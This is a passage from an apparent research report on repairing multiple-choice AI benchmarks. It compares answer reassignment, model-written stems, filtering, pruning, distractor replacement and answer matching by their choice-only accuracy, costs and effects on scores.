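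Pooling gives much less protection once the questions are visible. On QuALITY, models picked one of the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% for random picks. A model that can tell which four options belong to a question can apply a choice-only cue to them just as it could without pooling. When Gemini 3.6 Flash picked from a question's own options, it was right 90.2% of the time, close to its ordinary score of 91.6%. The elimination credit doesn't measure reliance on choice-only cues, because some cues still work after pooling and some of the lost points came from partial knowledge that let a model rule out distractors.

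Eltahir and colleagues also removed the articles but kept the questions and options. Eight models lost 56% of their accuracy on multiple choice and 49% on the pools, so pooling didn't make the scores depend more on the articles.

In a variation that would remove the cue completely, five questions about one article would share their five correct answers as options, and each question would be asked separately. Every option would be correct once, as in a complete set of versions, and nobody would have to write new stems. But the items would probably be easy, because models picked an option belonging to another question only 3% to 18% of the time.

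## Whether language models can rewrite the questions reliably, and what it costs

Reassigning the answers in a large benchmark means writing thousands of new stems. A language model can do this far more cheaply than people can, but a new stem is useful only if it makes the target answer correct and every other option wrong. Only one published experiment comes close to measuring how often models do this. In the results discussed here, models' answers agreed with their own rewritten questions between 44% and 71% of the time.

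### Models answering questions they rewrote themselves

In Mancoridis and Hitzig's "Previous Answer" test, a model rewrites a question so that the option listed just before the original answer becomes correct, changing as little as possible and not revealing the new answer. The same model then answers the rewritten question, and a final prompt checks whether it picked the intended option.

They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large. A model that guessed among four options would pick the intended one 25% of the time, so they rescaled the raw agreement rate $p$ to

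$$\frac{p - 1/4}{1 - 1/4}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results for four of the models, with raw rates and approximate intervals worked out from the published scores and standard errors:

| Model | Chance-corrected agreement | Raw agreement | 95% interval for the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 60% | 35% to 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.47 | 60% | 29% to 91% |
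| GPT-5.1 | 0.42 | 57% | 32% to 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 44% | 21% to 68% |

The intervals are wide because each model was tested on only about 10 to 17 items, judging by the standard errors. That is far too few to rank the models. In a companion test, the models had to change the question so that a new option, "None of the above", became correct. Of these four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best (0.71) and GPT-5.2 did worst (0.13).

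Mancoridis and Hitzig got a somewhat better result with a larger sample, collected for a separate analysis of medical errors. It has scores for 440 combinations of model and medical concept. The average on the "Previous Answer" test was 0.61, which corresponds to about 71% raw agreement. The spread of the scores suggests that each combination contributed about one rewritten question.

For comparison, when people rewrote the *COPA* premises, the majority of three crowdworkers chose the intended answer for 97% of a sample. That is 0.94 after the same correction for chance, since each question has two options. A majority of three people is a more reliable solver than one model answering once, so the comparison slightly favors the human writers.

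Several features of the test raise or lower the models' figures. Mancoridis and Hitzig left out questions that the model had answered wrongly in their original form, which removed many of the hardest ones. They also counted an answer naming several options as a success if it included the intended one, so a stem with two correct answers could pass.

Other exclusions instead remove some of the questions that are easiest to reassign. The test skips a question if the model can't name a general concept behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't name one for a question about which tribe Crazy Horse led, with the options Apache, Comanche, Sioux and Iroquois. Replacing Crazy Horse with Quanah Parker would make Comanche correct.

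Some of the failures are also due to chance. When the researchers repeated 15 of these tests five times each, an average of 85% of the runs agreed with the most common outcome (the lowest possible figure is 60%). This was the least stable of their 12 tests. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The prompt for DOPE, the system that hides altered questions in exam files, also steers each stem towards a chosen distractor, but Shekhar and colleagues don't report how many of the new stems were valid. The closest figure they give is that the two versions of DOPE detected between 82.1% and 99.9% of AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. That figure depends both on the quality of the stems and on whether the models read the hidden text. It also includes stems that abandon the original subject, which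 are much easier to write.

### Bad questions and bad answers

Mancoridis and Hitzig wanted to know whether models apply concepts consistently, so any disagreement counted as a failure. Someone repairing a benchmark needs to know what caused it. A bad stem gives the item a wrong key, while a wrong answer to a good stem leaves the item intact. There are four possible outcomes:

| Does the stem make the target the only correct option? | Does the model pick the target? | What has happened |
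|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The item is sound and passes |
| Yes | No | The item is sound, but the model answered it wrongly |
| No | No | The stem is bad, and the check caught it |
| No | Yes | The stem is bad, and the check missed it |

An agreement rate combines the top and bottom rows of this table. A model could end up in the bottom row on the entropy item from MMLU-Pro, for example. If the target answer is 3.2 J/K but the rewritten question still asks for the total entropy change, a model that leaves out the surroundings both when writing the question and when answering it will get 3.2 J/K each time, and the wrong key will pass.

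The models answered about 13% of the original multiple-choice questions wrongly, and the test excluded those questions. If the rewritten questions were about as hard as the originals, the models' mistakes alone probably wouldn't explain the reported disagreement rates of 29% to 56%, so many of the rewritten stems were probably bad. However, a model that had memorised the original question might choose the old answer even when the new stem was good. The disagreement would then be mistaken for a sign of a bad stem, when it actually came from the memorisation that answer reassignment is meant to expose.

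The simplest way to separate the causes is to have people who know the subject solve a sample of the new items. A cheaper way is to have each model answer the questions the other models wrote. If all the models do badly on one model's questions, those stems are probably bad. If one model does badly on everyone's questions, the fault is probably in its answers.

Mancoridis and Hitzig had GPT-5-Pro check whether 200 outputs drawn from all their tests followed the formatting instructions, and it flagged 37. They then reviewed ten flagged outputs and ten that had passed, and found no clear violation in any of the 20. This suggests that models rarely break rules such as "don't reorder the options". But they had told GPT-5-Pro not to judge whether the content was correct, so the audit doesn't show how often the intended answer was right.

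High agreement can even be a bad sign. Suppose a model writes a good stem 70% of the time, and the solver picks the target for 95% of the good stems. The quality of the finished benchmark then depends on how often the solver also picks the target for a bad stem:

| Solver picks the target for a bad stem | Agreement rate | Wrong keys among the items that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 2% |
| 25% | 74% | 10% |
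| 50% | 82% | 18% |

As the solver shares more of the writer's mistakes, the two agree more often and the benchmark gets worse. A model checking its own questions is especially likely to repeat its mistakes. Requiring two solvers to both pick the target would cut the 10% in the middle row to about 3% if the solvers made their mistakes independently. But Mancoridis and Hitzig cite earlier findings that leading models often make the same errors, so the solvers' mistakes may not be independent.

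Their own results give another reason to distrust self-agreement. Models with higher self-agreement in the 12 tests also tended to repeat more of a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes. This held after allowing for accuracy on medical exam questions, but disappeared when they compared different concepts within the same model. The medical task is quite different from rewriting questions, so this is only a warning that a model can be consistent and wrong.

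Solvers can also agree on the answer to a question that isn't worth asking. In one puzzle from the study, three books sit on a shelf, with the purple book to the right of the blue one and the black book second from the left. The correct option is that the blue book is leftmost. Changing "second" to "first" makes another option correct, "The black book is the leftmost". The edit is small and any solver will agree with the new key, but the stem now states the answer.

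### Flaws that earlier automatic repairs introduced

Nobody has audited a benchmark after full answer reassignment, but Balepur and colleagues ran their *BenchMarker* toolkit on three revised benchmarks. Each revision achieved what its makers intended, but two introduced other flaws.

MMLU-Pro, the most relevant case, was meant to be harder than MMLU, and the average accuracy of ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63%. But the share of items in which a distractor seemed to be correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The listed answer is "zero", but a model had added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from models choosing between two correct answers.

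Filtering HellaSwag to produce GoldenSwag reduced the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, and the share with conspicuous differences in option length from 52% to 43%. But the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Redux, which mainly corrects wrong keys in MMLU, raised accuracy from 79% to 81% without a noticeable change in writing flaws.

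Balepur and colleagues also tested direct rewriting. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen-235B items from TruthfulQA, along with a list of the writing flaws the toolkit had found, and asked for corrected versions. Before rewriting, 97% of the items had at least two flaws. Afterwards, 64% to 68% still did, and only 26% to 32% had none. Depending on the model, 56% to 68% of the rewritten items contained a new flaw.

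These percentages are approximate because language models flagged the flaws. The best single judge matched human labels for writing flaws about 82% of the time, so some of the "new" flaws may be false alarms. The task was also broader than answer reassignment, where the options can't be changed.

That restriction rules out an invented distractor like "does not change", but a new stem can still make two existing options correct or fit only some of the options grammatically. In the recycling item with the soda can, "this item" in the stem doesn't match the plural "used styrofoam plates". If a rewritten stem matched only its target in this way, a reader could find the key without understanding the question, and a choice-only test wouldn't detect the cue.

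### What wrong keys do to scores

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a solver who knows every true answer scores 95%. For less knowledgeable solvers the loss is smaller, because they sometimes hit a wrong key by mistake. Suppose a solver finds the true answer with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the other $k-1$ options at random. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, and every item still has one true answer among its options, the expected score is

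$$(1-e)\,p + e\,\frac{1-p}{k-1}$$

With four options, this gives:

| True accuracy | Score with 5% wrong keys | Score with 10% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| 60% | 57.7% | 55.3% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Wrong keys therefore lower the scores of the best models the most. A model that knows 97% of the answers would score about 92% if 5% of the keys were wrong, and someone comparing this with its score on the original benchmark might conclude that the model had relied on choice-only cues. Wrong keys also shrink the gaps between models, by about 7% when 5% of the keys are wrong.

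Items with two correct options cause a similar loss. If 10% of the items have a second correct option, and a knowledgeable solver picks each correct option half the time, the solver loses five percentage points of accuracy.

The choice-only retest can't detect badly rewritten questions. When the correct answer is drawn uniformly at random, a reader who sees only the options will score at chance even if the stems are nonsense, so a benchmark in which every key was wrong would still pass. A team therefore has to measure the accuracy of its keys separately.

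### Testing the model that wrote the questions

Wrong keys can favor a model that wrote the stems. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and two models answer all the other items correctly. If one of them wrote the stems and repeats its own mistake on four fifths of the wrongly keyed items, it scores 99%. The other model scores 95% if it matches none of the wrong keys. A model from the same family as the writer could gain part of this advantage, because it probably has similar training.

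The solver that checks the stems can gain even more. Suppose it answers 80% of sound new items correctly, and the team discards the rest. If it gives the same answers in the final test, it will score 100%. An equally able model will also score higher if it tends to miss the same items, but usually by less. Discarding items can also bring back choice-only cues. Rewriting each failed stem for the same target instead doesn't remove the solver's advantage, because the team keeps rewriting until that solver answers correctly.

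Requiring a particular model to solve every item limits how hard the new benchmark can be, because few of the questions will be beyond that model's ability. For graduate-level questions, a team may need experts to approve some of the stems that the model fails to answer correctly.

The safest choice is to use writers and solvers from model families that the benchmark won't test. That is difficult for a general benchmark, since the strongest writers are usually the models that people most want to compare. Alternatively, two models from different companies could each write a random half of the stems. In the example above, each would score 99% on its own half and 95% on the other, or 97% overall. They would tie, but both would still score two points higher than an equally good model that wrote no stems. Comparing each model's scores on the two halves would reveal the bias.

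### The cost for a whole benchmark

Each attempt at a new stem takes at least two model calls, one to write the stem and one to solve the question. If 60% of attempts pass, as they did for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the self-agreement test, an item needs about 1.7 attempts and 3.3 calls on average. A benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 items, would need about 40,000 calls. The strictest version of the procedure requires a passing stem for every option before the draw, which takes about ten times as many calls when there are ten options.

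People are slower. Chandak and colleagues report that their annotators spent about one minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts. At those rates, checking 12,000 items once would take:

| Design | Model calls | Human checking at 1 minute per stem | Human checking at 5 minutes per stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new stem per item | 40,000 | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |
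| A new stem for each of ten options | 400,000 | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

At an assumed price of one cent per model call and $50 per hour of human checking, the smaller design would cost $400 for the calls and at least $10,000 for the checking. Long reasoning or a panel of solvers would raise the cost of the calls. Running all of *BenchMarker*'s checks for writing flaws would also add 19 calls per item, or 228,000 in total.

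The human estimates may be too low. Chandak and colleagues' annotators reviewed existing questions, while someone checking a reassigned item has to confirm that the target is correct and the other nine options are wrong. For numerical items like the one about entropy, a short program can do part of this checking by calculating the answer and comparing it with every option.

People would also have to write the stems that models can't. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of passing, about 6% of items still have no passing stem after three attempts. That is nearly 770 of the 12,000, and writing those by hand at ten minutes each would take about 128 hours. The number could be higher, because a model that fails to write a stem for an option once is likely to fail again.

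A team that can't check every item can check a random sample of the items that passed. Reviewing only the items on which the writer and solver disagreed would miss the mistakes they share. A sample of 300 takes five hours at one minute each. If the reviewers found no wrong keys, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If they found 15, it would probably be between 3% and 8%. The team would then have a good estimate of how much wrong keys lower the scores, but it wouldn't know which of the other 11,700 items to fix.

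## How other repairs have fared on the same test

Writing and checking thousands of new stems is a lot of work, so an easier repair would be useful if it worked. Researchers have tried deleting the items that can be answered from the options alone, replacing the distractors, changing the number or kind of options, and removing the options. They have measured choice-only accuracy for most of these repairs, but not yet for answer reassignment.

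### Deleting the items a model can guess

The obvious repair is to delete the items a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tested this on UA-JudgeExam, a set of 11,990 four-option questions for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts. The state commission that selects judges published the questions and answers in July 2024.

One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "Perform various everyday transactions". The civil code uses the word "minor", so a reader who knows the code can pick the correct answer without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 38.3% from the options alone. Simple rules scored much lower. Always choosing the longest option scored 27.8%. Searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the wording of each option scored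 12.8%, because exactly one option appears in the legislation for only a fifth of the items.

To filter items, Ovcharov showed Haiku each item's options eight times in random orders and rejected the item if Haiku chose the correct answer at least five times. Random guessing would get 2.7% of items rejected. Haiku chose correctly all eight times on 1,419 items, compared with fewer than one expected from guessing. The filter kept 8,128 items (68%), and Haiku scored 20.4% on them, below the 25% expected by chance.

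GPT-5.6, a much stronger OpenAI model that was not used in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly without being given the question.

Some of a score like this could come from a preference for certain positions. The other models saw each item once, in its published order, and the key comes first in 29.0% of the kept items but last in only 22.3%. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated what each model's position habit would earn by itself:

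$$\text{habit} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j\, g_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of the model's answers at position $j$, and $g_j$ is the share of items whose correct answer is in that position. Subtracting the habit from the choice-only accuracy leaves an excess that reflects the content of the options.

| Model | Choice-only accuracy, kept items | Position habit | Excess | Choice-only accuracy, sample of rejected items |
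|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 24.0% | −0.3 | 61.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 | 80.0% |

(Sonnet's excess differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 92% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of its score. Without the correction, that score would look like evidence that the model had found cues.

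In November 2026, Ovcharov tested more models on the kept items. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an excess of 24.0 points and GPT-5.4 had 10.5. Altogether, four of the 18 models not used for the filtering had an excess of more than about three points.

Ovcharov tested whether the strong models had memorised the published questions by hiding one distractor in each item of a sample and asking the model to reproduce it. Knowing the law doesn't help, because the examiners made the distractors up. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden text almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the items. But without the question, they were no better at finding the key on those items than on the others. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of their excess accuracy without the question, though the test didn't cover GPT-5.6.

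The filter did remove real cues. If kept and rejected items are weighted by their share of the unfiltered set, Llama 3.3 70B would have scored about 36% on that set and GPT-5.6 about 60%. Filtering brought the Llama model down to chance but lowered GPT-5.6's score by only about nine points.

The filter may also have made comparisons between models less fair. It kept the items on which Haiku tends to prefer a distractor, including 3,517 on which the model never chose the key. When the question was hidden, most of the other models chose the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were unrelated. A model with Haiku's preferences could therefore be at a disadvantage on the filtered benchmark.

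Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will survive. That should help against current models. He also conjectures that future models will find cues the filters missed, and that each new round of filtering will remove the items that best separate strong models from weak ones.

Answer reassignment doesn't have this weakness, because the new correct answer is drawn at random, regardless of what any model can guess. But many of these legal items would be hard to reassign. "Perform various everyday transactions" isn't a phrase from the code, so it's hard to think of a legal question that it answers.

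### A filtered benchmark that became easier to guess

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter filter to the 10,042 validation items of HellaSwag. They first removed items with language errors, implausible text, several good answers or options of very different lengths. Then they removed every remaining item that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the passage. They released the 1,525 items left, about 15% of the original set, as GoldenSwag.

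The repair passed its creators' own test, since the smaller models scored below chance on GoldenSwag without the passage. But a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

One likely reason is that in every surviving item, a person wrote the correct answer and a model wrote the distractors, so a classifier can learn to tell their writing apart however strict the selection is.

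The filter may even have added a cue. The ten models chose whichever ending they rated as the most probable text. Removing the items where that ending was correct leaves a larger share where it is wrong, and a classifier can learn to avoid it. The prompted models couldn't learn this, which would explain why they fell below chance while the trained classifier improved. Discarding the messiest items could also have made the remaining ones easier to classify. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

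### Pruning by surface features

A filter can also target specific features of the text instead of a model's guesses. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 pairs of one true and one false answer. They measured six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
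- how much it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

A simple classifier using only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negation was by far the most useful feature. The word "nothing", for example, appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

Their pruning method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair $i$ a score for how strongly it supports the pattern the classifier has found:

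$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

$\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for feature $f$. $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is its average over all pairs. The last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole and 0 otherwise. A pair therefore scores high if its true answer contains "no" and scores 0 for that feature if its false answer does.

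The program deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the classifier's AUC falls to 0.53 or less. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The program then puts back any deleted pair that it can restore without raising the AUC above 0.53. Retraining matters because each deletion changes which features are useful. When the researchers scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

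Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs and cut the classifier's accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. When AFLite, the filtering algorithm behind WinoGrande, cut the set to the same size, the AUC was 0.603, compared with 0.528 for Audit-Prune. That comparison favours Audit-Prune because the test used the same six features that guided its deletions. The 52.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well a trained language model would do on the 476 pairs, and Namjoo and colleagues warn that a low score on their audit doesn't show that the set is free of cues.

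Two sets of 131 new pairs give better evidence that pruning removed something harmful. In the first, the false answers have the features typical of TruthfulQA's true answers, and the true answers are plain statements. Nine classifiers, most of them built on small language models, learned to recognise true answers from either the full or the pruned TruthfulQA. On the first set, training on the pruned version significantly improved the scores of five classifiers. The score of the one built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected by chance. On the second set, whose answers had no deliberate cues, no classifier's score changed significantly. Pruning seems to have weakened the classifiers' reliance on the features without removing it.

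The deletions also changed what the benchmark covers. All six questions in the "Misinformation" category survived, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics did. The right answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing will happen, so the negation is part of what the question tests. Model rankings changed little. The rank correlation between the pruned and full versions was 0.915 over 14 models, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

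Namjoo and colleagues prefer deletion to rewriting because new text has to be checked, while people have already verified the answers in the surviving pairs. This is an advantage over answer reassignment, where a bad stem makes the key wrong. However, deletion can't bring back the superstition questions, whereas writing new stems might.

### Replacing the distractors

Ovcharov also tried replacing each item's distractors with true legal statements, taken from the correct answers to other questions in the same field of law and matched for type and length. Sonnet 4.6's choice-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 items, while its accuracy with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

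The score fell below chance because of how Ovcharov chose the new distractors. He took all three from questions similar to the item's question, so they resembled one another and the key was the odd one out. Sonnet tended to pick one of the distractors. When he chose distractors similar to the key instead, the pattern reversed, and he found no rule that brought the score to chance.

Ruling out Sonnet's choice and guessing among the rest would score only 27.7%, as calculated earlier. A trained classifier might do much better, because it could learn to look for the odd one out directly.

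Reusing answers can bring choice-only accuracy closer to chance. Given only the choices, BERT scored 27.7% on the film-still questions in *From Recognition to Cognition*, but it is an old model, and a current one might find more cues.

Having a model write new distractors carries a different risk, because the model may recognise its own writing. In another of Ovcharov's tests, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the distractors and a second model checked that they were wrong. Without the question, Sonnet scored 38.1% on these items, compared with 27.4% on the original versions of the same 113 items. Recognition may explain the higher score, but the sample is too small to be sure. Ovcharov advises against using distractors from any model family that the benchmark will test.

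### Fewer options, or "None of the above"

The two-option TruthfulQA is a repair meant to stop readers from picking the odd one out. But the two remaining answers can still differ in style, and the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 83% from the answers alone.

Chance is now 50%, so the classifier's 83% isn't directly comparable with scores on the original version. After the same correction for lucky guesses as in the first section, the classifier could solve about 66% of the items, compared with about 74% for the decision tree that Turner and Kurzeja built for the original. The gap means little because one method is a trained model and the other a pair of handmade rules, but a large majority of the items remained solvable.

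Adding options doesn't reliably help either, as the classifier's scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro showed. Answer pooling mostly fails to hide which options belong to which question.

*WiCkeD*, which replaces a random option with "None of the above", reports no choice-only accuracy, but a rough minimum follows from the design. In a four-option item, the original key survives three times out of four. A classifier that finds it 39% of the time, as the trained one did on MMLU, should do at least as well with one distractor gone. On the altered items it would score at least

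$$0.75 \times 39\% \approx 29\%$$

About a fifth of the MMLU items stay unchanged because they ask for the best answer. Including them raises the estimate to about 31%, compared with 39% before the change and 25% by chance. A reader who could always spot the original correct answer would score 75% on the altered items by choosing it whenever it was there, and 100% by also choosing "None of the above" whenever it was missing.

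The 18 open models in the study lost about 12 points on average on the altered benchmarks. This drop doesn't measure how much they had relied on cues, because a model that answered every original question correctly without using cues, but never chose "None of the above", would still lose 25 points on the altered four-option items.

### Options that point into the stem

LEXam, a set of questions from Swiss university law exams, was the only benchmark in Ovcharov's study without a measurable choice-only cue, and nobody had repaired it. In its 1,655 four-option items, the stem lists numbered statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% from the options alone. With the stem, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%.

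Both choice-only scores are slightly below 25%, which might be due to models favouring certain answer positions. Ovcharov argues that the format itself prevents choice-only cues, because an option like "i and iii" contains no legal claim that a model could recognise.

That goes a little too far, because combinations can have their own cues. Suppose the options are "i and ii", "i and iii", "i and iv" and "ii and iii". If the writer made the wrong options by changing one part of the correct one, the numerals that appear most often are more likely to be in the correct option. The two prompted models found no such pattern, but a trained classifier might.

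A bigger problem is that the choice-only test hides the text most likely to contain cues. A benchmark designer could shuffle the options of any four-option item, move them into the stem as statements i to iv, and offer "i", "ii", "iii" and "iv" as the new options. Choice-only accuracy would fall to exactly 25% on average, but a model taking the full test would read the same text and could still pick the longest or most carefully worded statement. For this format, a fair test would hide the question but show the statements.

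Answer reassignment also has to pass that stricter test. It can if the correct answer is drawn uniformly at random, because the order of the statements on the page doesn't matter.

### Removing the options

In answer matching, the model sees only the stem and writes its own answer, so it can't use choice-only cues. A second model, the matcher, then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the original key.

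Chandak and colleagues tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They graded the answers of Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and compared each method with the program's verdicts. Their measure of agreement was Scott's pi:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

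$P_o$ is the share of answers on which two methods agree, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares each method marks correct. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so $\pi$ is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

| Method | Agreement with the program (Scott's pi) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging answers without seeing the key | 0.72 |
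| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option the model rates as most probable, without listing the options | 0.07 |

Because about half the answers were correct, a pi of 0.97 means the matcher and the program agreed on about 98.5% of them. Even a very small model can agree this closely, because comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem.

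Most of the disagreements for multiple choice (85%) were cases where the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without the options. Lucky guesses explain only some of these, because pi would still be about 0.75 if a model solved 52% of a set of four-option items and guessed at random on the rest. The options must also have affected the results in other ways. Choice-only cues are one possibility, but a model can also rule out options or work backwards from them, so the 0.26 doesn't measure cues alone.

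The main drawback is losing questions. Many stems, such as "Which of the following is true?", make no sense without options, and others have several good answers. Filtering by a model's ratings cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to about 5,500. Chandak and colleagues then had people check 800 of these, and only 493 passed. These results suggest that a little over a quarter of MMLU-Pro is suitable, though this estimate is rough because the sample was balanced across subjects. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 126 of 198 passed.

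Running the test without options costs no more than multiple choice, even with a large matcher, because the shorter responses save enough to cover the matcher's cost. Models write longer responses when they see options because they often solve the problem first and then try to reconcile their answer with the list.

A model might also get undeserved credit from the matcher by answering vaguely or giving several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, to reveal models that do well only with the matcher. Multiple-choice benchmarks without cues would still be useful for that comparison.

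### The repairs side by side

In the table below, the accuracies for GoldenSwag and the two-option TruthfulQA come from a trained classifier, and those for the legal exams come from prompted models. A prompted score is only a minimum, so the table can't rank the repairs precisely. Figures marked "derived" follow from a repair's design and were not measured.

| Repair | What changes | Choice-only accuracy afterwards (chance) | Does it depend on the model used for cleaning? | Main cost |
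|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with one model (UA-JudgeExam) | Items that Haiku 4.5 can guess are gone | 20.4% for Haiku, 51.5% for GPT-5.6 (25%) | Yes, heavily | 32% of the items |
| Filtering with ten models and quality checks (GoldenSwag) | Guessable and flawed items are gone | 93% (25%) | Yes | 85% of the items |
| Pruning by surface features (TruthfulQA) | Pairs that reinforce six features are gone | 52.2% for a classifier using those features (50%) | It depends on the choice of features | 40% of the pairs, unevenly across topics |
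| Distractors from other items (UA-JudgeExam) | Three new distractors per item | 16.8% for Sonnet 4.6 (25%) | No, but it depends on the rule for choosing distractors | A reverse cue |
| Model-written distractors (UA-JudgeExam) | Three new distractors per item | 38.1% for Sonnet 4.6, which wrote them (25%) | Possibly | Checking that each distractor is wrong |
| Two options (TruthfulQA) | One distractor per question | 83% (50%) | No | Lucky guesses are right half the time |
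| "None of the above" (*WiCkeD*, on MMLU) | One random option per item | At least about 31%, derived (25%) | Slightly, since a classifier picks the items to leave alone | A fifth of the items stay unchanged |
| Options that point into the stem (LEXam) | Nothing, since the exams already use this format | 22.8% for two models (25%) | No | Cues can remain in the stem |
| Answer matching | No options | Not applicable | The grading depends on the matcher | More than half of the questions |
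| Answer reassignment with a uniform draw | A new stem for every item | 25% with four options, 10% with ten, derived | No, but the accuracy of the keys depends on the writer and the solver | Writing and checking the stems |

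## What a lower score after reassignment shows

Suppose a model scores 85% on a four-option benchmark, and 72% after a team reassigns the answers with a uniform draw. The loss of choice-only cues may account for some of the 13-point drop, but other changes could also lower the score.

The score may be lower because the model memorised some of the original items, and that memory is useless with the new stems and keys. The new questions may also be harder or test something different, as happened with the entropy item. Some of the new keys may be wrong. If 5% are, a model that should score 85% will score about 81%. Chance is a less likely explanation, because with 1,000 items the standard error of the difference between the two scores is under two points.

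A score that stays at 85% is ambiguous too, since easier questions could make up for a lost cue.

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) addresses a similar problem with questions about videos. It removes the video, hides the question, shuffles the options and relabels them, because each test rules out only some explanations. A reassigned benchmark needs several comparisons for the same reason.

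### Separating the causes

A uniform draw provides one of these comparisons without extra items, because about a quarter of four-option items get a new stem but keep the same key. On those items, the old cues and any memory of the correct option still lead to the right answer. If the model does much better on them than on items whose key changed, it may be relying on cues or memory. A forced swap produces no such items, so the team would have to write them separately.

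The team also needs unpublished items, which the model can't have memorised, and people who know the subject to answer every version. The people's scores show how much harder or more error-prone the new questions are. Nobody appears to have run this whole comparison on a reassigned benchmark, so the scores below are invented:

| Test-taker and items | Original stem and key | New stem, original key | New stem, different key |
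|---|---|---|---|
| Model, published items | 85% | 81% | 69% |
| Model, unpublished items | 80% | 78% | 70% |
| People, published items | 90% | 88% | 84% |

The model's 72% is the average of 81% on a quarter of the items and 69% on the rest.

Rewriting the stem without changing the key lowered the model's score by 4 points on published items but only 2 on unpublished ones. Memory of the original wording therefore explains about 2 points of the drop on published items. People's scores also fell by 2 points, so the other 2 are probably due to the rewriting making some questions harder or faulty.

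When the key changed, the model's score fell another 12 points on published items and 8 on unpublished ones, so remembered answers account for about 4 points of the loss. People lost 4 points from the same change, which suggests that harder questions or wrong keys account for another 4. That leaves 4 points for choice-only cues. Only three quarters of the items have a new key, so each of these causes lowers the overall score by 3 points.

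In total, memory accounts for 5 of the 13 points, harder or faulty questions for 5, and cues for only 3.

The subtraction is rough because it assumes that the causes simply add up, that the unpublished items have similar cues, and that a harder question lowers people's and models' scores by the same number of points. People can use cues too, so part of the drop in their scores may come from losing those cues. Showing people the options alone would help to check this. Experts would have to review the items that people got wrong to tell hard questions from wrong keys.

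The comparison also needs many items. With 1,000 four-option items, only about 250 keep their original key, and the 12-point gap has a standard error of 3 points. That is precise enough to show that the gap exists, but not to distinguish it from the 8-point gap on unpublished items. Writing a stem for every option would help, because every item would then appear with its original key and with new ones.

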